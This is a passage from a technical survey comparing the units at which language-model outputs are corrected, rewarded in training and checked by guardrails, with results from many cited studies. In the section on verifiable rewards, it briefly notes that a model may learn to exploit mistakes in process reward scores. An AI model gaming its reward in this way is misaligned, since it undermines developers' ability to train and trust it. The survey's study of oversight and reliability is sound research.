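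Discarding the text after a correction wastes any of it that was good, but it spares the annotator from repairing the consequences of the error. Three annotators worked on 21 prompts asking for image descriptions. Their median time per prompt was 330 seconds with onPanda and 681 seconds when they edited the finished response by hand. Yang and colleagues explain that an error often recurs throughout a response. An annotator editing by hand has to find every occurrence, whereas with onPanda the model usually stays consistent with the first fix. The two tools also have different interfaces, so the unit of correction may not account for all the time saved.

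In the acceptable responses from StepFun's regular use of the tool, the model still generated 97.0% of the tokens, while annotators selected 2.1% and typed 0.9%. The tool saves annotators work only when errors are rare, because an annotator who has to stop the model to fix every line might as well write the text. Yang and colleagues have not yet tested whether training on these corrections improves a model.

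People often disagree about which token to correct. When four annotators worked on the same responses, two of them chose the same position 30.95% of the time, and positions within four tokens of each other 44.44% of the time. If a response describes a picture of a blue van as "a red lorry", one person might replace "red" and another might replace "a".

Language models do much worse at this task. GPT-6 found the annotator's position in 24.46% of faulty responses and also made the same replacement in 15.83%. These figures understate its ability, because people often disagree on the correction and a different but sensible one counts as wrong. More worryingly, GPT-6 accepted only 17.38% of the responses that the annotators had accepted, so such an automatic token corrector would keep interrupting text that needs no change.

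### Checking claims while the model writes

A factual claim gives the corrector something definite to check, but a sentence may contain several claims. For example, "The bridge opened in 1932 and spans 503 metres" contains two, and the corrector may need to change only one.

*Improving Factuality with Explicit Working Memory* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes EWE, a system from Meta that pauses after complete sentences. One model extracts the claims from the new text and another compares them with search results. If a claim is false, EWE stores the correct information in a memory that the original language model can read, deletes the sentence and has that model rewrite it.

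The table compares EWE with other methods on four sets of factual prompts, using Llama 3.1 70B. The score depends on both the share of claims that search results support and the number of supported claims, so a short, cautious answer loses points.

| Method | LongFact | Fava | AlpacaFact | Biography |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 64.3 | 52.0 | 63.8 | 37.1 |
| Documents supplied before writing | 72.7 | 56.8 | 66.0 | 43.8 |
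| Revision after writing, with documents | 67.4 | 52.6 | 64.0 | 38.2 |
| EWE | 75.9 | 61.0 | 66.9 | 49.7 |

EWE beat revision after writing on all four sets, and checking more often always helped. But the revision method tended to shorten the answers, which explains much of its low score, so the gap reflects more than the benefit of early correction. Supplying documents at the start improved the LongFact score by 8.4 points, compared with 11.6 for EWE.

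Ko, Baek and Hwang (2025), in *Efficient Real-time Refinement of Language Model Text Generation*, compare the two units more cleanly. They used the same checker and the same corrector, GPT-4o, to rewrite either each false sentence or the whole of any answer that contained one. For answers by the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to ambiguous questions, both methods raised the overall score from 26.4 to 32.3. Sentence-level rewriting needed fewer new tokens because it left the other sentences alone. However, Ko and colleagues split the answers into sentences only after generating them in full, so the original model never continued from a correction. The experiment therefore does not test the main advantage claimed for correcting early.

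### Does an early correction improve the text that follows?

In *From Architecture to Output*, Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026) collected 111 answers in which a model had stated a wrong fact and then built on it. When they replaced the first wrong fact with the right one and let the model continue, the share of answers with a later error fell from 92.5% to 48.1%.

This result is less encouraging because, in the control condition, replacing the wrong fact with a different wrong fact reduced later errors about as much. The questions were obscure, and the models answered only 2 of the 111 correctly when asked separately. Sadi and colleagues suggest that any replacement may break the chain of elaboration, or that some of the later errors were unrelated to the first. In either case, a correct fact did not supply the knowledge needed for the next sentence, and nearly half of the answers still needed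 another correction.

An early error also matters little if nothing later depends on it. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) reports that falsifying details such as the date of birth in the first sentence of biographies lowered the factual precision of the second sentence by only 0.5%. A wrong date of birth need not affect a list of someone's films in the way that a wrong number of pizzas affects the price.

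Mathematics has many such dependencies, and a program can check an equation without using a language model. In *Catch It Where It Happens*, Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer (2026) used such a program to test each equation as the model wrote it. If an equation fails, the system discards the few tokens after that step but keeps the error. It then adds a note in the model's own voice, saying that the two sides differ and that it will redo the step, but leaves the model to find the correction.

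Accuracy rose from 62.4% to 68.0% for a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, from 45.2% to 48.2% for a Gemma model and from 23.4% to 24.8% for a small Qwen model. It rose by 6.0 to 10.2 points on answers with a detectable error and barely changed on the others, which is good evidence that the corrections caused the improvement. Most of the largest model's gain came from problems it had solved on some attempts and failed on others, so the note helped it use a skill it already had.

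### Correcting claims after the model has finished

A corrector can also work on a finished answer. The method in *Decomposing and Revising What Language Models Generate* (2025) splits the answer into single facts, retrieves evidence for each and edits any that conflict with the evidence, so its checking unit is a claim. *FactCorrector* (2026) passes a critic's feedback on a long answer to a second model, which revises the answer.

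In a long document, oversight can also intervene at the section, a unit between the sentence and the whole response. *RH-RAG* (2026) describes a system that writes one section at a time and checks its claims before adding it to the document. If evidence supports at least 80% of the claims, the system accepts the section. Otherwise it retrieves more evidence and revises the section, up to three times. A section with ten claims can therefore pass with two unsupported ones.

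All of these methods can damage correct text. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) follows individual claims through repeated corrections. Of 59 false claims in one audit, 38 were fully corrected. But in 15 other cases, the checker wrongly rejected a true claim and the corrector turned it into an error. Another 11 claims were medically defensible but had no support in the guidelines, and the corrector weakened them until the checker no longer rejected them. Of the 76 rejected claims that remained in the final answers, 27 had originally been correct. A test that scored only the first drafts would have missed this damage.

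Rewriting risks the most harm when the draft is already good. When Ko and colleagues used GPT-4o to correct its own answers without supplying documents, the factual score fell from 34.8 to 29.6 with whole-answer rewriting and to 29.4 with sentence-level rewriting, so the smaller unit did not prevent the harm. Repeated rewriting adds to the harm. *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) tracks claims through chains of language models. Of the changes from one model to the next, 54.6% corrected or weakened a claim, but 15.2% deleted or overcorrected one. The longer chain removed more false claims but also lost more true ones.

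Developers can limit the damage by letting the corrector read a larger unit than it may change. In *Self-Correction Can Amplify Hallucinations* (2026), the corrector receives the complete response and a list of doubtful claims. Under its instructions, it may correct or remove only those claims, may not add new details, and may change other text only to keep the response coherent.

### Which faults each unit can repair

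| Fault | Token | Sentence | Whole response |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wrong word | Replaces it, and the model rewrites what follows | Rewrites the sentence before the model builds on it | Must find every place where the word or its consequences appear |
| A false claim | Often too early to judge | Can check a complete claim | Can check every claim, but must also repair text that depends on a false one |
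| A flawed plan | Only by returning to the word where the plan began | Only if the flaw is visible in the newest sentence | Can replace the plan, but has to write the new one itself |
| A contradiction between distant passages | Can change the later passage | Can change the later passage | Can change either passage |

A flawed plan is hard to repair in small pieces because each piece may be correct. If a response plans a Sunday trip around a bus that runs only on weekdays, the departure time, the fare and the walk from the stop may all be right. Elimelech and colleagues' program has the same weakness because it tests each equation without reading the problem. It can overlook a misread question, a poor strategy or a false premise behind a correct calculation.

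Stream Aligner can change only the newest sentence, so it cannot remove a plan that began five sentences earlier. To remove such a plan, a system has to return to where it went wrong, as some sampling methods do. The method for long conversations in *ACR* (2026) rewrites a false statement in place, but if the line of reasoning has failed, it deletes everything after the last sound point. An onPanda annotator can do the same by choosing an early token. Aligner can replace the whole plan at once, but a 2-billion-parameter corrector may not be able to devise a better plan than a 70-billion-parameter model did.

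A sentence-level corrector can fix a contradiction only if the later passage is the wrong one. Suppose a report opens by stating that sales rose and states forty sentences later that they fell. A corrector that rereads the earlier text can notice the conflict when the second statement appears. If sales rose, it can correct the new sentence. If they fell, it can't change the opening, so it can only leave the contradiction or make the second statement false as well. A corrector that works on the finished report can change the opening, provided the user has not yet read it.

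## Choosing the unit of reward in training

A corrector repairs one response, but the original model may make the same mistake in the next. Training changes the model itself, and the developer has to decide how much text each reward covers. One score for a 300-token answer doesn't show which words earned it, a problem researchers call credit assignment. Scoring every token, however, means assigning values to fragments of words.

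### One score shared by every token

Reinforcement learning adjusts the model's weights after each batch of sampled responses. For one response, the basic update is

update = Σₜ cₜ · ∇ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here ∇ log p is the direction in which to move the weights to make token yₜ more likely, and cₜ is the token's credit. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, the model writes several responses to the same prompt, and every token in a response gets the same credit:

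c = (the response's reward − the group's mean reward) / (the group's standard deviation)

If two of four solutions earn 1 for a correct answer and the others earn 0, every token in the correct solutions gets a credit of +1 and every token in the wrong ones gets −1. According to the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), most training methods for language models still give all tokens the same signal.

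He and Li (2026), in *Expected Reasoning-Step Return Unifies On-Policy Learning from Rewards and Teachers*, measured how well this shared credit matches each step's contribution, meaning how much the step changes the share of endings that reach the right answer. They took 30,000 reasoning steps by a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model and had the model write 128 endings from each point they compared. In successful solutions, 32.6% of the steps lowered the chance of success, and in failed solutions, 30.2% raised it. A reward for the whole response would make these harmful steps more likely and these helpful steps less likely. The percentages are rough, because the average contribution had a magnitude of only 0.02 to 0.03, while the standard error for a single step can reach 0.06.

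Shared credit still works because good steps occur more often in successful solutions, so mistakes in assigning credit partly cancel over many samples. Finer credit could reach the same result with fewer samples, but the effects of small units are hard to measure. He and Li chose steps over tokens partly because the effect of one token is often too small to estimate efficiently. Detecting an effect half as large takes about four times as many endings.

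### Segments that begin where the model is uncertain

Yin and colleagues looked for a unit that is shorter than a response but still meaningful on its own. They start a new segment wherever the entropy of the next-token distribution exceeds a cutoff, which is 1.75 in their main experiments. In "The Eiffel Tower opened in 1889", "Tower" is easy to predict after "Eiffel", so it stays in the same segment. Many other verbs could replace "opened", so a new segment probably starts there.

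Nobody labels the segments. The reward model learns from ordinary preference pairs of complete responses. It scores each of a response's n segments, and the average becomes the score of the response:

e(x, y) = (1/n) · Σᵢ r(segment i),  summed over i = 1, …, n

This average replaces r in the usual preference loss. Yin and colleagues chose the average because the preferred responses in their data seemed better throughout, and they expect other datasets to need other rules.

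They then train the language model with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm older than GRPO, to maximise the sum of the segment rewards. Before that, they normalise the rewards, which means subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation. A single mean for all segments causes trouble because greetings and other openings tend to score low. After the subtraction, their rewards would be strongly negative, and the model would learn to leave them out. Yin and colleagues therefore fit both quantities to the segment's relative position p = i/n:

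mean(p) = a · ln p + b,  standard deviation(p) = c · ln p + d

Finally, they divide each segment's reward evenly among its tokens, so a reward of 0.6 for a three-token segment becomes 0.2 per token.

### Four units compared

Yin and colleagues trained Phi3-mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model from Microsoft, with four units of reward. AlpacaEval 2.0 compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with those of a GPT-4 model. Its length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's preference for long answers. Arena-Hard uses 500 harder prompts and a win rate without this correction.

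| Unit of reward | AlpacaEval, length-controlled (%) | Arena-Hard (%) | Characters per AlpacaEval answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 18.89 | 25.1 | 1,473 |
| Whole response | 27.05 | 31.3 | 2,164 |
| Sentence | 25.56 | 32.8 | 2,626 |
| Token | 27.82 | 27.2 | 1,940 |
| Segment | 31.05 | 34.0 | 2,257 |
| Segment, scored by the whole-response reward model | 14.39 | 11.1 | 691 |
| Whole response, scored by the segment reward model | 27.15 | 30.9 | 2,079 |

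Of the four units, segment rewards scored highest on both benchmarks, but the order of the other three differed. Token rewards were 0.8 points ahead of whole-response rewards on AlpacaEval and 4.1 points behind on Arena-Hard. Sentence rewards did better on Arena-Hard, perhaps because they produced the longest answers and the plain win rate doesn't correct for length.

On two other models, token rewards beat whole-response rewards on both benchmarks. Each cell gives the AlpacaEval score, then the Arena-Hard score.

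| Model | Start | Whole response | Token | Segment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi3.1-mini | 14.93 / 14.5 | 19.39 / 19.5 | 22.48 / 23.2 | 26.19 / 28.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | 16.31 / 10.4 | 21.20 / 18.7 | 23.84 / 26.0 | 25.11 / 30.4 |

Phi3-mini had already gone through preference training, while these two models had only been trained on example answers. That might explain why the units ranked differently, but no experiment tested it. A developer can't assume that either unit is better for a new model.

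The advantage of segment rewards also depends on how they are normalised and assigned to tokens. When Yin and colleagues normalised all of Phi3-mini's segment rewards with one mean and one standard deviation, the AlpacaEval score fell from 31.05 to 17.34. Two other simple methods gave 19.64 and 20.30. All three scores are far below the 27.05 for whole-response rewards, so a developer who switches to segments but keeps the old normaliser could get worse results. Placing each segment's reward on a single token instead of dividing it among the segment's tokens lowered the AlpacaEval score to 25.98 but raised Arena-Hard to 39.1, with much longer answers.

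### Reward models outside the unit they learned

Yin and colleagues got the 14.39 in the table when they trained a language model on segment scores from a reward model that had learned to compare complete responses. The language model became worse than before training, and its answers shrank to less than half their original length. Such a reward model's scores for unfinished text can be unreliable, as in tokenwise steering. Using a segment reward model to score complete responses did little harm, because it had learned to make its average scores agree with people's choices between complete responses.

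Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference*, found the same asymmetry with sentences. Their reward model reads the whole prefix, so its output at the end of a sentence describes everything up to that point. To isolate the sentence, they take a difference:

reward(sentence i) = r(x, sentences 1 to i) − r(x, sentences 1 to i − 1)

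Suppose the reward model's output is 0.1 after the prompt, then 0.5, 0.9 and 0.7 after the first, second and third sentences. Each sentence's reward is the change in output, so the rewards are 0.4, 0.4 and −0.2. They add up to 0.6, the last output minus the first, so training on the plain sum would produce an ordinary whole-response reward model. Qiu and colleagues avoid this by giving each sentence a learned weight before adding the rewards.

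Researchers used sentence rewards to train a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and compared it with models trained in other ways. Win rates above 50% mean that the model trained with sentence rewards did better.

| Opponent | Win rate (%) | Length-controlled win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 79.1 | 62.0 |
| Whole-response reward | 58.5 | 51.4 |
| Token reward | 53.4 | 62.8 |
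| Sentence reward from the whole-response reward model | 76.5 | 59.5 |
| Whole-response reward from the sentence reward model | 55.8 | 53.4 |

The model trained with mismatched sentence rewards lost almost as often as the one trained without reinforcement learning. Two teams have thus found that a reward model for complete responses works poorly as a source of rewards for smaller units of text. The evidence that sentences are a better unit than whole responses is weaker, because their advantage nearly disappears when the comparison controls for length.

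Sentence rewards looked worse in Yin and colleagues' AlpacaEval results, but their "sentences" also ended at commas and colons. Qiu and colleagues used a trained splitter that distinguishes full stops from decimal points. Their scoring method also mattered, since a version without the differences and the learned weights won only 40.1% of comparisons with the full version, while the whole-response reward model won 44.0%.

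### Scoring every token

Some token-level reward models take their scores from a language model's own probabilities. *Discriminative Policy Optimization for Token-Level Reward Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shows a weakness of this approach in a worked arithmetic problem, where one such model gave high rewards to line breaks but not to the dollar amounts that decided the answer. The paper's own reward model, Q-RM, which doesn't generate text, learns a score for each token from preference pairs, so that the better response has the higher average score.

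Chen and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with 70-billion-parameter reward models. The table gives the model's average accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems after training with PPO and with REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm.

| Reward model | PPO (%) | REINFORCE (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole response | 46.7 | 48.6 |
| Four earlier token-level models | 46.7–48.5 | 45.8–47.6 |
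| Q-RM | 52.6 | 53.3 |

With REINFORCE, all four earlier token-level reward models did worse than the whole-response model, so scoring individual tokens does not by itself explain Q-RM's success. On AlpacaEval, Q-RM's length-controlled lead over the whole-response model was only 1.7 points with PPO and 0.5 with REINFORCE. Few tokens in an open-ended answer matter as much as a single number can in a mathematics problem.

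Chen and colleagues also found that the whole-response reward model was more accurate than Q-RM at picking the better of two complete responses, yet training with it produced a worse language model. Developers often select reward models by this kind of accuracy, but for token rewards a short training run is a safer test.

### Penalising only the false words

During training, tokens receive credit only after the response is complete, so an evaluator can read a whole claim before deciding which words were wrong. *BALTO* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to reduce statements that the supplied documents don't support.

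Many responses contain a few false words. When Qwen3-8B answered financial questions, an average of 2.77% of its tokens were false, but 94.7% of groups of eight responses included at least one with a false claim. A penalty on the whole response falls mostly on words that were fine, and the model may learn to say less.

In BALTO, a language model extracts the factual claims from a response, checks them against the documents and marks the smallest part of each false claim that makes it false. In "The museum opened in 1987", that may be just the year. If N⁻ tokens are false and N⁺ tokens belong to supported claims, the credits are:

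- −1 for each false token
- N⁻/N⁺ for each token in a supported claim
- 0 for every other token

If a response has three false tokens and 60 supported ones, each supported token gets +0.05, and the credits add up to zero. If a response has no false claims, all its credits are zero, so the model gains nothing by padding it with safe facts.

The next table gives results for Qwen3-8B on the financial questions. Faithfulness is the share of responses without a false claim. Informativeness measures how well the responses preserve the information in the original model's answers, and the last column is the product of the two.

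| Training | Faithfulness (%) | Informativeness (%) | Product (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.6 | 100 (reference) | 34.6 |
| GRPO, reward for having no false claims | 90.2 | 39.1 | 35.3 |
| GRPO, reward for the share of correct claims | 91.7 | 51.1 | 46.9 |
| BALTO | 92.5 | 57.9 | 53.6 |
| BALTO, penalising the whole false claim | 82.4 | 46.8 | 38.6 |
| BALTO, no credit for supported claims | 78.2 | 36.1 | 28.2 |
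| BALTO, missing 20% of false tokens | 87.5 | 55.7 | 48.7 |
| BALTO, treating 20% of supported tokens as false | 76.5 | 43.4 | 33.2 |

Whole-response rewards removed false claims almost as well as BALTO but lost more information. BALTO's advantage depends on accurate labels. Wrongly penalising true words did much more damage than missing false ones, and the evaluator is prone to the more harmful error. Human annotators checked 90 samples and found that about 19% of the claims the evaluator had labelled false were not false.

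With the smaller Qwen3-4B, BALTO still had the highest product of the training methods on the financial questions, but its 37.3 was well below the untrained model's 57.1. BALTO raised faithfulness from 57.1% to 88.7% but removed more than half of the information.

*Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026) describes a related method that handles several rewards at once. It runs the model over its finished response with and without the information a particular checker uses, then gives most of that checker's reward to the tokens whose predictions change most. If a database query fails because of one column name, the penalty falls mainly on that name.

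### When a program can check the answer

In mathematics and programming, a program can often check the final result, so developers don't need a reward model for whole responses. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* treats training on such verifiable rewards as a separate stage from training on preferences. *VeriGate* (2026) points out that adding a process reward model brings back a risk the check avoids, because the step scores may be biased and the language model may learn to exploit their mistakes.

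Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, tested whether finer rewards are worth their cost. They cut each solution at five fixed positions and sampled four endings from each cut. The credit for each piece is the change in the share of endings with a correct answer. These endings made up 91% of all the tokens generated in training. For a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the result depended on what they held equal:

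| Held equal | Accuracy compared with rewarding only the answer |
|---|---|
| Number of updates | +1.5 points |
| Training time | −7.8 points |
| Tokens generated | −14.3 points |

With the same number of tokens, training that rewarded only the answer made 584 updates, while training with the finer reward made 50. Sampling one ending per cut narrowed the gap at equal training time to 2.2 points. Singh and colleagues also replaced the sampled endings with a small model that predicts success from hidden states. One version was 0.7 points ahead at equal tokens but 0.7 points behind at equal training time.

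This is strong evidence against using extra sampling to get finer rewards, at least for small models and solutions of a few hundred tokens. It doesn't contradict Chen and colleagues' results. Their whole-response reward came from a learned model, whereas Singh and colleagues' came from checking the answer, and finer rewards add less when the whole-response reward is already accurate.

Information about individual steps can help when it takes almost no extra work to obtain. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model on school mathematics problems that come with worked solutions. The model reached 63.73% accuracy when rewarded for the share of steps that matched the worked solution, compared with 53.75% when rewarded only for the answer. However, they averaged the steps into one reward per response, so the gain came from better information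 rather than a smaller unit of reward. The model trained with step rewards also learned to write longer and less coherent solutions. On 45 problems, only 22% of its solutions were logically sound, compared with 40% when only the answer was rewarded.

Dividing a reward more finely adds no information by itself. *ProCredit* (2026) describes training agents with a reward for progress on each turn. Spreading that reward over the turn's tokens lowered task completion by 8.3 points for a 4-billion-parameter model and 3.6 points for a 9-billion-parameter one.

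A compromise is to measure only the parts of a response that seem decisive. In *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a judge model proposes one stretch of an agent's work, and the system samples endings that start before the stretch and endings that start after it. If the stretch raised the chance of success, its tokens receive a bonus on top of the GRPO credit that all tokens share. Otherwise they keep only the shared credit, so a poor choice by the judge wastes some computation but does not by itself change the reward.

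Singh and colleagues improved accuracy more by choosing better problems than by using finer rewards. Training on problems that the model was predicted to solve about half the time raised the accuracy of two models by 0.5 to 1.0 points at equal training time. Doubling the initial learning rate brought ordinary training within half a point of that result, so a developer should tune the ordinary method before adding a finer reward.

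## How errors build up between checks and across them

Training lowers a model's error rate but seldom to zero, and even a low rate matters when an error has many chances to occur. The size of the checking unit determines the number of chances. If the unit is long, the model can make several mistakes before an overseer checks the text. Shorter units require more checks, which give a guardrail more chances to flag harmless text and a system that steers by scores more chances to follow a wrong score.

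### Mistakes the model makes between checks

Suppose a solution needs L = 12 steps, the model gets each step right with probability p = 0.7, and a perfect checker looks after every m steps. If it finds a mistake, the model rewrites everything since the last check. A stretch of m steps passes with probability pᵐ, so the model writes each stretch 1/pᵐ times on average:

expected steps written = L / pᵐ

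| Steps between checks | Chance that a stretch passes | Steps written | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 17 | 17 |
| 2 | 49% | 24 | 12 |
| 3 | 34% | 35 | 12 |
| 4 | 24% | 50 | 12 |
| 6 | 12% | 102 | 17 |
| 12 | 1.4% | 867 | 72 |

When a model makes frequent errors, it has to write about 50 times as much if the checker reads only finished solutions as it does if the checker reads every step. Waiting until the end doesn't reduce the number of checks either, because the checker has to read an average of 72 solutions to find a good one. The difference is much smaller for an accurate model. With a 1% error rate, the model writes an average of 12.1 steps if the checker reads every step and 13.5 if it reads only finished solutions.

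Botta, Li and colleagues (2025) work out an extreme case in *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation*. The model picks D binary digits by coin flips, and only one string is acceptable. On average, the system needs 2D calls to the model with a perfect check at every digit, and D · 2ᴰ with a check only at the end. For 12 digits, that is 24 calls against 49,152.

Most tasks have no perfect checker, but repeated sampling can sometimes replace one. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, gave each step of a puzzle to a separate model call and sampled answers until one was k votes ahead of every other. In the worst case, where all wrong votes agree with each other, the chance of choosing the right answer is

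P(correct) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

If single answers are right 99% of the time, requiring a lead of three votes gives about one error in 970,000 steps, and a lead of four gives one in 96 million. The puzzle, Towers of Hanoi with 20 disks, takes 1,048,575 moves. The chance of a flawless run is therefore about 34% with a lead of three and 99% with a lead of four. The system completed more than a million steps without an error.

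Voting also works better on short units. At p = 0.7, most single steps are right but only 49% of two-step stretches are, so in the worst case voting would pick a wrong stretch more often than a right one. The formula also assumes that votes are independent. Meyerson and colleagues discard answers with signs of trouble, such as a broken format, partly because their errors tend to be correlated.

### Why the steps are not independent

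The power pᵐ assumes that a step is equally likely to be right wherever it comes. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested this with a task that needs no planning. In each turn, the model looks up the number assigned to a word and adds it to a running total. If accuracy were constant, the number of turns a model could complete without a mistake, with a success rate of s, would be

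H = ln s / ln p

At 99% accuracy per turn, a run would have a 50% chance (s = 0.5) of getting through 69 turns without a mistake. Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first turn, yet fewer than half of its runs were still free of mistakes by turn 15.

To find out why, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with correct or incorrect ones. The more wrong answers the history contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. Larger models handled long histories better but were still sensitive to errors in them. Qwen3 models that reason before answering were not, even when every earlier answer was wrong. The effect may therefore be weaker in current reasoning models, although the task was far simpler than most of their work.

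Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, found a similar pattern in long answers that a program can check item by item. Across more than 50 models, when 15% of the earlier items were wrong, later items were right only about half the time. Hard problems could produce this pattern even if no error caused another, so the researchers also edited earlier items and had models regenerate the next one. The task was to replace each DNA letter with its partner, so editing earlier items didn't change the correct answer for the next one.

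Inserting mistakes lowered accuracy, and correcting mistakes raised it by less. The share of mistakes in the whole answer affected accuracy about twice as much as the share in the last ten items. A corrector that repairs only the most recent items would therefore leave much of the accuracy loss in place. Length also affected accuracy separately, but 95% of that effect appeared within the first 67 items.

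*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) offers a simple formula for errors that lead to more errors:

qₜ ≈ q · (1 + c)ᵗ⁻¹

Here qₜ is the chance of an error at step t, q is that chance when no earlier step contained an error, and c measures the influence of earlier errors. With invented values of q = 1% and c = 0.1, the chance of an error is 2.9% at step 12 and 16% at step 30. The paper does not fit the formula to data.

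These effects don't necessarily change the table of expected steps. In a flawless stretch, every step follows only correct steps, so p should be the model's accuracy when the text so far contains no mistakes. Errors that cause other errors then affect only stretches that the checker would reject anyway. But if a developer estimates p from ordinary long outputs, the average includes steps that follow mistakes. This makes the estimate too low, so infrequent checks look more wasteful than they are.

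Clustered errors can mislead in the same way. *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026) calculates that ten items with 90% accuracy each are all correct with probability 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, if they are independent. It adds that the true figure can be lower when one wrong assumption causes errors in many items. For a fixed average accuracy, such clustering normally raises the figure. If the ten items are always either all correct or all wrong, the text has no errors 90% of the time. The average is still one error per text, but one text in ten contains all the errors.

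Counting tokens can further exaggerate how errors build up. If each of 500 tokens had an independent 1% chance of a fatal error, only 0.7% of responses would be correct. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that errors concentrate in a few key tokens, while grammar and context largely determine the rest. If only 20 key tokens each carried that 1% risk, 82% of responses would be correct. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) does derive exponential decay with length, but it assumes that errors add up, so it doesn't account for a model noticing and repairing a mistake.

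### False alarms across many checks

If each of K checks on a harmless response raises a false alarm with probability a, independently of the others, then

P(at least one false alarm) = 1 − (1 − a)ᴷ

With a false-positive rate of a = 0.1% per check, checking only the finished response would block 0.1% of harmless responses. If each response has 160 tokens in 16 of SentGuard's short "sentences", checking after every sentence would block 1.6%, and checking after every token would block 15%. Checking after every token would block 80% of harmless responses ten times as long.

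In practice, the checks are strongly dependent on each other. Scores at neighboring tokens are usually close because the prefix at token 100 contains all the text that the guardrail read at token 99. A sensitive topic may keep the score high for a whole sentence, while most harmless responses never come near the threshold. Suppose false flags come in runs of eight tokens. At a false-flag rate of 0.1% per token, a harmless 160-token response has an average of 0.16 flagged tokens, or 0.02 runs. Only about 2% of harmless responses would then contain a false alarm. A rule that waits for two flagged tokens in a row would remove isolated flags but few of these runs.

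Errors that are correlated across checks build up more slowly than independent ones, but they still build up. When Li, Sheng and colleagues applied a classifier trained on complete responses to every prefix, the share of harmless responses it wrongly stopped rose from 7% to 37%. If it had made independent errors at a rate of 7% per token, it would have stopped almost every 100-token response. Part of the difference may come from the stopping rule, which they had tuned.

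A developer doesn't need to know how strongly the checks are correlated. Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025), in *E-valuator*, define the false-alarm rate as the chance that the score ever crosses the threshold during a run that should have continued. They designed their method for agents, but it can be adapted to guardrails:

1. Run the guardrail on a set of harmless responses, with the checking schedule planned for live use.
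2. Record only the highest score in each response.
3. Set the threshold so that very few of these maximums exceed it, with a margin for the limited size of the sample.

Each response counts once, however many checks it contains. Guaranteeing with probability 1 − δ that a threshold's false-alarm rate will be at most α requires a sample of at least ln δ / ln(1 − α) harmless responses. For 95% confidence, a limit of 1% takes 299 responses and a limit of 0.1% takes 2,995. Live responses must also resemble the sample, so a threshold set on short answers may fail on long ones.

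A higher threshold misses more harm, and Sadhuka and colleagues reduce this loss by changing what the system compares with the threshold. At each step, they estimate how much more likely the whole sequence of scores would be in a failing run than in a successful one:

Mₜ = P(scores so far | failing run) / P(scores so far | successful run)

If the ratio is exact, the chance that it ever reaches 1/α in a successful run is at most α, whatever the number of checks. At α = 0.1%, the evidence for failure would have to reach 1,000 to 1. In practice, the method estimates the ratio from examples and sets the threshold from the maximums. In tests with three agents and six datasets, it controlled false alarms better and caught more failing runs than thresholds on the original scores. On one dataset, stopping runs early kept up to 90% of the agent's accuracy with 80% of the tokens.

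### Small biases in steering

An overseer that steers never has to block anything to cause harm. It influences every choice, so a slight bias can change the response as a whole. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, show this with an alphabet of three letters. The original model picks A, B or C at random, and a response is acceptable if it contains no C. The value of a prefix without a C is the chance that the remaining letters will avoid C too:

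V = (2/3)^(number of letters still to come)

Acceptable responses should contain A and B equally often. Suppose the overseer's scores are exact except that they are 10% too high whenever the newest letter is A. Tokenwise reweighting then picks A with probability 1.1/2.1, or 52.4%.

| Length | Average number of As with exact scores | With the 10% bias | Standard deviation | Distance between the distributions |
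|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 52.4 | 5 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 523.8 | 15.8 | 0.55 |

The distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never overlap. At length 1,000, for instance, 23% of responses should contain at least 512 As, but 78% do with the biased scores.

The number of extra As grows in proportion to the length H, while random variation grows only with √H, so the effect of a bias ε relative to that variation is proportional to ε√H. No single score is more than 10% wrong, but the system makes a new biased choice at every letter, so it is about 13,800 times as likely to write 100 As as to write 100 Bs, when the two should be equally likely. An accuracy test would miss the problem because every response still avoids C.

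Longer blocks reduce the bias. If the system samples blocks of ten letters in proportion to their scores, the bias affects only the last letter of each block. A 1,000-letter response then contains 100 biased choices, and the distance falls from 0.55 to 0.19. But only one random block in 58 avoids C, so the model has to write about 57,700 letters, compared with 1,500 for single letters. Both letter counts come from L/pᵐ, where L is the response length, m is the block length, and p = 2/3 is the chance that a random letter is not C.

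Some errors don't build up this way. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that tokenwise steering does not amplify errors if the mistaken scores are exactly right for some other reward, because early scores then agree with later ones. They suggest this is why scores derived from a language model's own probabilities often steer better than scores from a separately trained value function.

### Feedback that comes one token late

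An overseer may also recognise a bad token only after reading the next one, as when "38" is followed by "eggs". In the second example from Rohatgi and colleagues, the model writes random 0s and 1s, and the reward favours 1s. With exact scores, steering would produce 73% 1s. But the overseer always gives a prefix the score that would be correct without its newest digit. Both candidates for the next digit get the same score, so the response contains 50% 1s, as it would without steering.

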